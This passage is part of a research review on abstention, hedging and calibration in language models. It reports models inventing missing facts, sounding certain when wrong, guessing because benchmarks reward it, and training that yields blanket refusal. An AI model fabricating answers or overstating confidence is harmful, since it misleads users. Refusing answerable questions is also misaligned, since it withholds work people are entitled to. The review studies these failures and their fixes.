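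Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this explanation directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In one version of the training, all the problems were answerable. In another, OpenAI's o3-mini had made 10% of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague, and the models were rewarded for replying "I don't know" to these.

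Training on answerable problems alone sharply reduced refusals in all four models. The table compares models trained this way with models also trained on unanswerable problems. The first two result columns show refusals, and the last two show correct answers.

| Model | Unanswerable maths | Unanswerable factual questions | School maths | 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
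| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

This is strong evidence for the proposed cause, because only the choice of training problems differed. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse maths problems, possibly because it said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

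Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, which is fair for MATH-500, a larger set of competition problems on which three of the four models lost nothing. The drops of 3 to 10 points on the 2023 competition are larger but less reliable, since it has only 40 problems. Some of the loss may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable, so the training sometimes rewarded models for refusing a sound problem.

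The results on factual questions are harder to interpret because all the factual questions were unanswerable and all the answerable ones were maths. A model that refuses 99% of the factual questions may have learned to recognise unanswerable ones, or it may now refuse most factual questions. BullshitBench has the same weakness.

### One missing number

Deleting all the context can make a problem obviously unanswerable. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made subtler changes. They define a missing-premise problem as one that had exactly one valid answer until a premise was removed. For example, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in total, but the length of each sprint (60 metres in the original problem) is missing.

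Each of 582 school maths problems had one number removed. The table shows how often models pointed out the missing number and either declined to answer or asked for it, and how many tokens they wrote on average.

| Model | Abstained | Tokens, number missing | Tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
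| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The reasoning model s1.1 abstained on 16.0% of the questions, compared with 44.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model it was built from. This drop is almost the same size as the one in *AbstentionBench*. There, o1 abstained on 95% of the school maths problems without their context, but here it abstained on only 55.7%, so a single missing number seems to be much harder to notice than missing context.

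Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed early that information was missing but hesitated to conclude that the question couldn't be answered. Instead, they kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. When asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and then answered 2.

Long reasoning doesn't by itself prevent abstention, however. When a number was missing, o1 wrote more than twice as much, yet it abstained more often than any other model. Some extra length is reasonable, since a careful reader has to check that the number can't be worked out from the rest of the problem.

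### Noticing the gap and carrying on

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, investigated whether reasoning models recognise that a problem is unanswerable even when they fail to decline it. They tested five open models on problems altered by o3-mini. Although the prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, they abstained on only 17–54% of the problems.

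The paper's title describes only some of the failures. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B invented the missing information and gave an answer in 27.8% of cases. In one such response, a model calculated the saving on an appliance using a $9.99 charge that wasn't in the problem. In another 55.3% of cases, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit. An unfinished response is unhelpful, but it gives the user no false information, and the model might have abstained if the limit had been higher.

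To see what the models had noticed, Liu and colleagues interrupted failed attempts at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the unfinished attempts, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. But repeated interruptions gave it many chances to do so, like the ten task versions in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often did so correctly. These explanations don't show that the models had already noticed the problem was unanswerable, because the request itself reveals that something is wrong.

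Their probe gives better evidence because they also tested it on answerable problems. It estimated from a model's activations whether a problem was answerable, and for most of the models it was right more than 80% of the time by the end of the reasoning. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, so it may partly have detected doubts the model had already written down. Detecting such doubts would still support the claim that models notice a gap without acting on it, but it wouldn't be evidence of hidden knowledge.

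The researchers then used the probe to prompt the model to abstain. When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, software inserted a strict instruction to stop if anything was missing and allowed the reasoning to end early.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Correct on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
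| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The models also more often gave correct reasons for abstaining, so the method did more than increase the number of "I don't know" answers. It requires no further training, but it requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

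Stopping Qwen3-8B early without the inserted instruction made it abstain more often, but also raised its rate of invented answers from 16.6% to 30.3%. This is another reason to suspect that ending the reasoning and asking for a final answer made s1.1 abstain less often in Meta's test.

### How people handle the same questions

People don't seem to need extra time to recognise an unanswerable question. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) recruited 126 people and analysed data from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person judged whether six questions were answerable, then typed an answer or described what was missing. Participants identified unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

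The researchers gave questions from the same two benchmarks to reasoning models from six families, and all of them abstained less reliably than people. The ordinary versions of these models had a much smaller gap, or none, between abstaining and answering. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the participants saw examples of both kinds of question and had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models' prompt mentioned that information might be missing, but the models had to raise the problem in their own words.

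People and models also seemed to make different mistakes. Someone asked to name the prime minister might assume the question was about their own country. Models were more likely to invent a typical number, such as the number of students on a campus, and calculate with it.

The models' reasoning usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter, which suggested a reward for stopping sooner. If a model writes n sentences of reasoning and first mentions missing information in sentence k, the reward is

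r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that mentions the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40 gets 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, it gets 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention, but the researchers checked for this and found that the mention generally came at about the same point or earlier.

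After this training, four small models abstained on unanswerable questions more often, by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning was 44% shorter. Penalising length in general lowered accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding only correct answers and appropriate abstentions lowered it by 2 points and also improved abstention. Much of the improvement may therefore come from including unanswerable questions in the training, as in Shi and colleagues' experiment, while the new reward mainly saves tokens. The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, so we can't tell how well the improvement carries over to other kinds of questions.

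### Rewarding a model for giving up

A model can also learn to abstain without seeing any deliberately unanswerable problems. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for abstaining, where c is between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than c.

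In practice, ordinary training methods can produce a model that always abstains. Early on, when the model solves few problems, abstaining is the easier way to earn a reward. Once it almost always abstains, it makes too few attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log P(not wrong)

As right answers become rare, log P(right) falls without limit, so training still pushes the model to solve problems. One model was trained with this method for five levels of caution, each with its own sentence in the prompt.

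On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These problems all have answers, so the model was abstaining on ones that were too hard for it. The 79.1% comes from a setting whose prompt told the model to attempt an answer even if it was unsure, so it is not a default rate.

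A fallback reward doesn't always reduce success. In a version of Minesweeper where the model could avoid losing by playing safe, wins rose from 67.4% to 77.4% with c = 0.5, and losses fell from 17.0% to 6.0%. The researchers suggest that playing safe kept the model in winnable positions.

The maths model was also tested on *AbstentionBench*, where its average F1 rose from 0.472 at a fairly bold setting to 0.677 at the most cautious one. An ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. But if half the questions are unanswerable, a model that always abstains gets 0.667, so we can't tell from the average alone how selective the maths model was. We would need its accuracy on the answerable questions to know how many correct answers it lost by being more cautious.

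### Which newer models have been tested?

Meta's researchers tested 20 models, three of them commercial (GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Later studies added newer open models, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found the gap between reasoning and ordinary versions in families including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The largest model they compared has 32 billion parameters. None of the studies of reasoning training tested the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. BullshitBench covers more recent commercial models, but its questions are nonsense rather than unanswerable. On that benchmark, more reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

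A 2026 competition on answering questions from supplied documents included Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GLM-4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.71–0.75 for these models, but the scores combine several measures of answer quality and don't measure how often each model abstained. All 97 unanswerable questions came without a document, so the winning team's software handled them correctly by replying "I don't have an answer" whenever the document was missing. The team notes that a realistic test would supply documents that don't contain the answer.

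## Hedging and stated confidence

A model's answer can include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain" to indicate how far to trust it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted these phrases in nine models' answers to 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The models were from 2023 and included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. With the standard prompt, only 5% of answers contained such a phrase, compared with 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 65% when it asked for a phrase of this kind.

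The 5% may understate how often these models hedge in conversation, because a multiple-choice question only requires a letter as an answer. But across all prompts except the standard one, more answers contained a phrase of certainty (20%) than a phrase of doubt (14%).

Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers that expressed doubt. The phrases carried some information, but "I'm certain" was not a reliable sign that an answer was correct. Getting a model to use such phrases is therefore much easier than getting it to use them when they are warranted.

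### What readers make of a hedge

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to these phrases. They showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...". The participants chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on about 90% of the replies that expressed certainty, about 10% of those that expressed doubt, and nearly 90% of those with no marker, so people seem to read a plain statement as a confident one.

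Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's whole answer, chose whether to rely on it or look it up, and then learned whether they had chosen well. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. When Marvin expressed doubt about all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, players chose well 97% of the time.

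In another version, Marvin sounded certain about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players chose well in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though the markers were reliable by then. When Marvin instead expressed doubt about five right answers, players did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. Misplaced certainty therefore had a more lasting effect than misplaced doubt, at least in groups this small.

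Zhou and colleagues say that players who met the overconfident Marvin relied on it too much, because they accepted 81% of its certain-sounding answers when only 66% were right. I don't think the scoring supports this. Relying on all of those answers would have earned an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points per answer, while looking them up would have earned nothing. The criticism would be fair where a wrong answer is much worse than having to check, as with the dose of a drug.

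### How human preferences discourage doubt

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 to find out where the models' confident style came from. The base model and a version trained on example answers expressed doubt more often than certainty, while a version also trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

In preference training, people choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Its scores then serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues used one open reward model to score different openings for replies to questions about capitals. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. As the paper describes them, these replies contained only the opening and named no capital,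 so they differed from the complete responses that people normally compare.

The preference data behind this reward model show the same tendency, but more weakly. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seem to have favoured text with neither. But writers tend to hedge when they know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts for other flaws.

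The base models' greater doubt may not reflect self-knowledge either. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "maybe it's" to trivia questions and had GPT-3 continue. It answered 47% correctly after phrases expressing doubt and 40% after phrases expressing certainty. In a popular training dataset, they found that text from question-and-answer websites tended to have phrases of doubt in the answers and phrases of certainty in the questions. They suggest that the model may be imitating how people use these phrases, without any link to its own uncertainty.

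### Calibration error and faithful hedging

Researchers test whether a model's confidence is justified by comparing the confidence it states across many answers with how often those answers are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

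ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0, but this model got 63 answers right, so it could also have reached 0 by stating 63% every time. The reader would then not know which answers to check. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table scores 0.65, while one that always states 63% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

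Researchers can also compare a model's wording with the model's own uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) estimates that uncertainty by asking the same question many times. If a model answers "It is X" but gives X in only 6 of 10 samples, the wording conveys a confidence of 1 and the samples suggest 0.6, a gap of 0.4. "It's probably X" would match the samples better.

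A longer response can contain several claims. Yona and colleagues give the example of a reply that flatly calls Barack Obama an American politician but adds "I think" and "I'm not sure" to his year of birth, so only the year carries a hedge. The faithfulness score averages the gap over all N claims:

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

Here dec is how decisive the wording of claim Aₙ sounds, from 0 to 1, and conf is the model's confidence in it.

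Faithful hedging warns readers about answers that vary between samples, but not about mistakes the model makes consistently. If a model names the same wrong city in all ten samples, its confidence is 1 by this measure, and it can state the error without hedging and lose no points.

### Stating a number

A numerical confidence level is less ambiguous than a word like "probably". In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow each answer with a statement such as "90% confidence". The stated levels were well calibrated, and remained moderately calibrated on questions that differed from the training set.

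Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied models that had gone through preference training. According to the summary in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the confidence these models stated was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. However, few people ask a chatbot for a percentage, so later work has focused on how models express confidence in ordinary wording.

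### Asking for more faithful wording

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured how faithfully 16 models' hedging reflected their confidence on ten sets of questions. For each answer, they drew 20 more samples to estimate the model's confidence, and a Gemini model rated how decisive each claim sounded. They gave every level of confidence equal weight in the final score, so a model with high confidence in most answers can't score well just by always sounding decisive.

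Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5 if its real confidence were spread evenly across the whole range, and many of these models sounded almost completely certain even when their sampled answers disagreed. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages to 0.50–0.62 when the best wording was chosen for each set of questions.

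Liu and colleagues then had other language models write more elaborate prompts, which described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On questions about people, places and works, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.57 with a simple request to 0.75, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.53 to about 0.73. With prompts that kept the examples but dropped the claim about self-awareness, both models scored between 0.68 and 0.69, so most of the improvement came from the examples.

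### Hedging everything

A common objection to hedging is that a model can add "I may be wrong" to every answer, which doesn't help a reader decide which ones to check. Yona and colleagues designed their measure to penalise both too much hedging and too little. It penalises excessive hedging within any single answer, because hedging a claim the model always makes creates a gap between its stated confidence and its consistency.

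The average score can still be high when hedges carry no information, though. Suppose a model words every answer as if it were 50% sure. The gap between its stated and real confidence is then never more than 0.5. If its real confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap is 0.25 and the model scores 0.75. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a 2026 paper that puts current models at 0.5–0.7, treats 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain but too low for one that always sounds unsure.

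We therefore can't tell from GPT-4o-mini's 0.75 whether the model hedged in the right places or only more often. People preferred responses written with the new prompts to those written with a simple request in 83% of comparisons. This suggests they didn't find the extra hedging useless, but a reader can like a cautious answer without being able to tell whether the caution is in the right place.

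Constant hedging does not improve a model's score on measures such as AUROC. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used AUROC in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, with a small model that converts wording into a confidence score. They trained this converter on crowd workers' ratings, and its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale. But they tested it on only 1,622 of 10,000 sentences, those for which at least three ratings fell within a set range, so its error on everyday hedges is probably larger. They accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

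The models answered SimpleQA's short factual questions under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to hedge when uncertain, and with a request to state their confidence as a number. Each cell gives the calibration error (lower is better), then AUROC (higher is better).

| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 |
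| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.29 / 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.19 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.56 |

By default, the wording of GPT-5, Qwen and Llama didn't indicate which answers were right. The instruction to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but GPT-5 hardly at all. GPT-5's numerical confidence ratings reached a score of 0.72, so it had some information about its own reliability that its wording didn't convey. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, but its numerical ratings were no better than chance. Poor results in one format therefore don't show that a model doesn't know when it is likely to be wrong.

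Some of Claude's improvement may come from refusing to answer. Tao and colleagues counted refusals as zero confidence when calculating AUROC and left them out of the calibration error, so a model that refuses its hardest questions can improve on both measures without hedging any better.

They also tried to change the default by training Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs of questions and answers, with hedges chosen to match how much the model's own samples disagreed. On plain questions from a set of real Google searches, its calibration error then fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the error barely changed (0.78 to 0.76), and AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58.

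### Does "probably" mean the same thing each time?

All of these tests interpret hedges as people would. A model could have its own consistent usage, such as writing "perhaps" whenever it is quite sure, and a reader who got used to this could still learn something about its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such usage in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. For each marker, they averaged the model's confidence, again estimated from repeated samples, over all the sentences that contained it.

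Within one set of questions, a marker's average was a fair guide to the model's confidence in new sentences, with a typical error of 0.08–0.16. Applying an average from one set to another raised the error to 0.12–0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Even if GPT-5's "probably" goes with high confidence in one subject, a reader can't assume that it does in another.

Different markers also had similar averages. The standard deviation of these averages was between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. If the mean is 0.7, for example, a standard deviation of 20% of that puts most markers between about 0.56 and 0.84. Liu and Cohan conclude that models struggle to distinguish levels of confidence by their choice of words.

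This is less certain for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models with the smallest spread, because a model that nearly always repeats its answer will have high confidence whichever marker it uses. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, but a few unusual sentences are enough to produce that range.

The ranking of the markers by confidence was more stable. Rankings from different sets of questions had a correlation of at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models. However, the ranking counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B, although it stayed the same in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

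Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. The spread between markers shrank in all four, such as from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B. We would expect this if the higher faithfulness scores came partly from models hedging everything to a similar degree.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model should hedge without being asked when it is unsure and use plain statements only when it is confident, which may be the most practical approach for readers. This fits how their participants read plain statements, and it only requires models to distinguish unsure answers from confident ones, the distinction they seem to make best. The approach would fail if the model hedged everything. Participants looked up about nine in ten hedged answers, so readers would still check almost everything from a model that always hedged, even if it was right 80% of the time.

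### How post-training distorts confidence

Post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable without making the model less accurate. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams, compared with 74.0% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that this training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

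One reason a language model can be overconfident is that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give this explanation in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* for why an assistant trained this way looked very badly calibrated. They corrected most of the problem on several tests by raising the temperature to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities. For example, it changes probabilities of 97% and 3% to about 80% and 20%.

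The temperature change never alters which option the model ranks first, so the training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence and left the underlying information in place. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change can't repair. The correction also applies to probabilities that users normally don't see, and doesn't by itself change the wording of an answer.

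The conversational format may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 finding that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing its own first answer made Gemma more confident in it. A model's stated confidence can therefore depend on whether the answer appears to be its own, as well as on the evidence.

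### Rewards for honest confidence

The usual reward for right answers takes no account of how confident the model is. (How such grading encourages guessing is a subject of its own.) Damani and colleagues add a penalty based on the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. With 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

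If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone wouldn't ensure this, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that strategy scores 0, while an honest attempt scores above 0 on average whenever p is above 0.

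Not every penalty works. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that uncertainty would often be justified. Then they tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets.

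| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model with the ordinary reward was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would produce the same figures. Its calibration error was lower than the base model's only because it was right more often. On the other questions, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

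The Brier penalty removed nearly all of the error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but this accounts for little of the improvement. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

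*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, another 2025 paper, reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on the maths and multiple-choice tests. The method uses the model's own token probabilities as the reward, which saves the cost of collecting correct answers to train on. However, it is not obvious how this reward could correct a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

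On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the Brier penalty still had an error of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Damani and colleagues trained it to write its confidence in a separate, labelled field. In the GPT-5 results, the confidence numbers were informative but the hedges were not, which is a reason to test whether such training also changes the wording of an ordinary reply.

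## Guessing or admitting ignorance on factual questions

A model can make up a fact even when the question contains no false premise and the model has made no earlier mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that training on text makes some false statements likely, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

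### Facts that appear only once

Their first argument is about facts that follow no pattern. Someone who knows a million birthdays is no better at working out the next one. Likewise, a model has to have read a particular birthday to know it.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a method due to Alan Turing, the chance that the next such statement would be about someone new is roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20%. If most people's birthdays had appeared several times, the text would probably have missed few.

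The model can't know the dates for that remaining 20%. If it writes about birthdays as often as its sources do, and about the same range of people, around 20% of its statements will be guesses, and about 364 in 365 of those guesses will be wrong. The errors come from facts the model never saw, and the number of facts it saw exactly once indicates how many unseen facts there are.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit that holds with at least 99% probability for any training method, provided the facts really are random:

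error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training statements. With s at 20% and 100 million statements, the second and third terms subtract about 2 percentage points, which leaves about 18% before accounting for δ. With only 1,000 statements, the limit falls below zero and is uninformative.

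The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model gives to its more likely responses with how often those responses occur in real text. A base model should have a small δ, because otherwise it could reduce its training loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large, since most texts that mention a birthday give the date. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them by replying "I don't know" to everything else.

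The birthday result is a special case of a more general link between writing true statements and recognising them. Recognition is measured with a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model is treated as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Apart from small corrections, a base model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate on this test. Whatever makes true and false statements hard to tell apart will therefore also lead the model to write false ones.

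A missing pattern is only one cause of these errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. They point out that models read tokens such as "SEE" instead of single letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the one D. The proof assumes error-free training text, so mistakes in real training text should add further errors.

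This theory can explain a false date without commitment. Its proof covers any model fitted to the distribution of text, including one that doesn't write word by word. An opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" does leave a model that doesn't know the date with no good way to continue, but the theory doesn't depend on this. Commitment can still cause errors, such as the false factors of 9677, in addition to those that follow from missing knowledge.

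### Why a guess costs nothing

Post-training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random, worth 1/365 of a point, scores better than abstaining.

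Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a 10% chance of guessing any other answer correctly. One model admits ignorance on the remaining 40 questions and scores 60. The other guesses on all 40 and scores about 64. A ranking by accuracy puts the guessing model first, even though it gives about 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro and the software-repair test SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response with made-up facts. They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can outweigh the effect of such scoring.

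### A penalty that sets a threshold

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

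p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t,

and since both sides contain −pt, that leaves p > t. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher than the threshold.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would score 0.2, so it should answer.

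| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to add such penalties to existing benchmarks and to state the confidence threshold in each question. Without a stated threshold, a model that is cautious enough for one penalty will answer too often or too rarely under another. With one, a model can do best at every level by answering exactly when its confidence is above the threshold. Testers could check whether a model does this by comparing its right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

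Arora and colleagues trained with the same rule on a different scale. Subtracting c, their reward for abstaining, from each of their three rewards and dividing by 1 − c gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c/(1 − c) for a wrong answer. They found that training on such a reward can produce a model that always abstains, so a scoring rule can be sound for grading a finished model and still cause problems in training.

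### Objections to the theory

Many facts are less random than birthdays. A person's name gives some hint of where they were born, and a company's name often suggests what it sells. With such patterns, a model can make fewer errors than the formula for random facts predicts. The proof also assumes each fact can be written in only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors to be more common when there are several.

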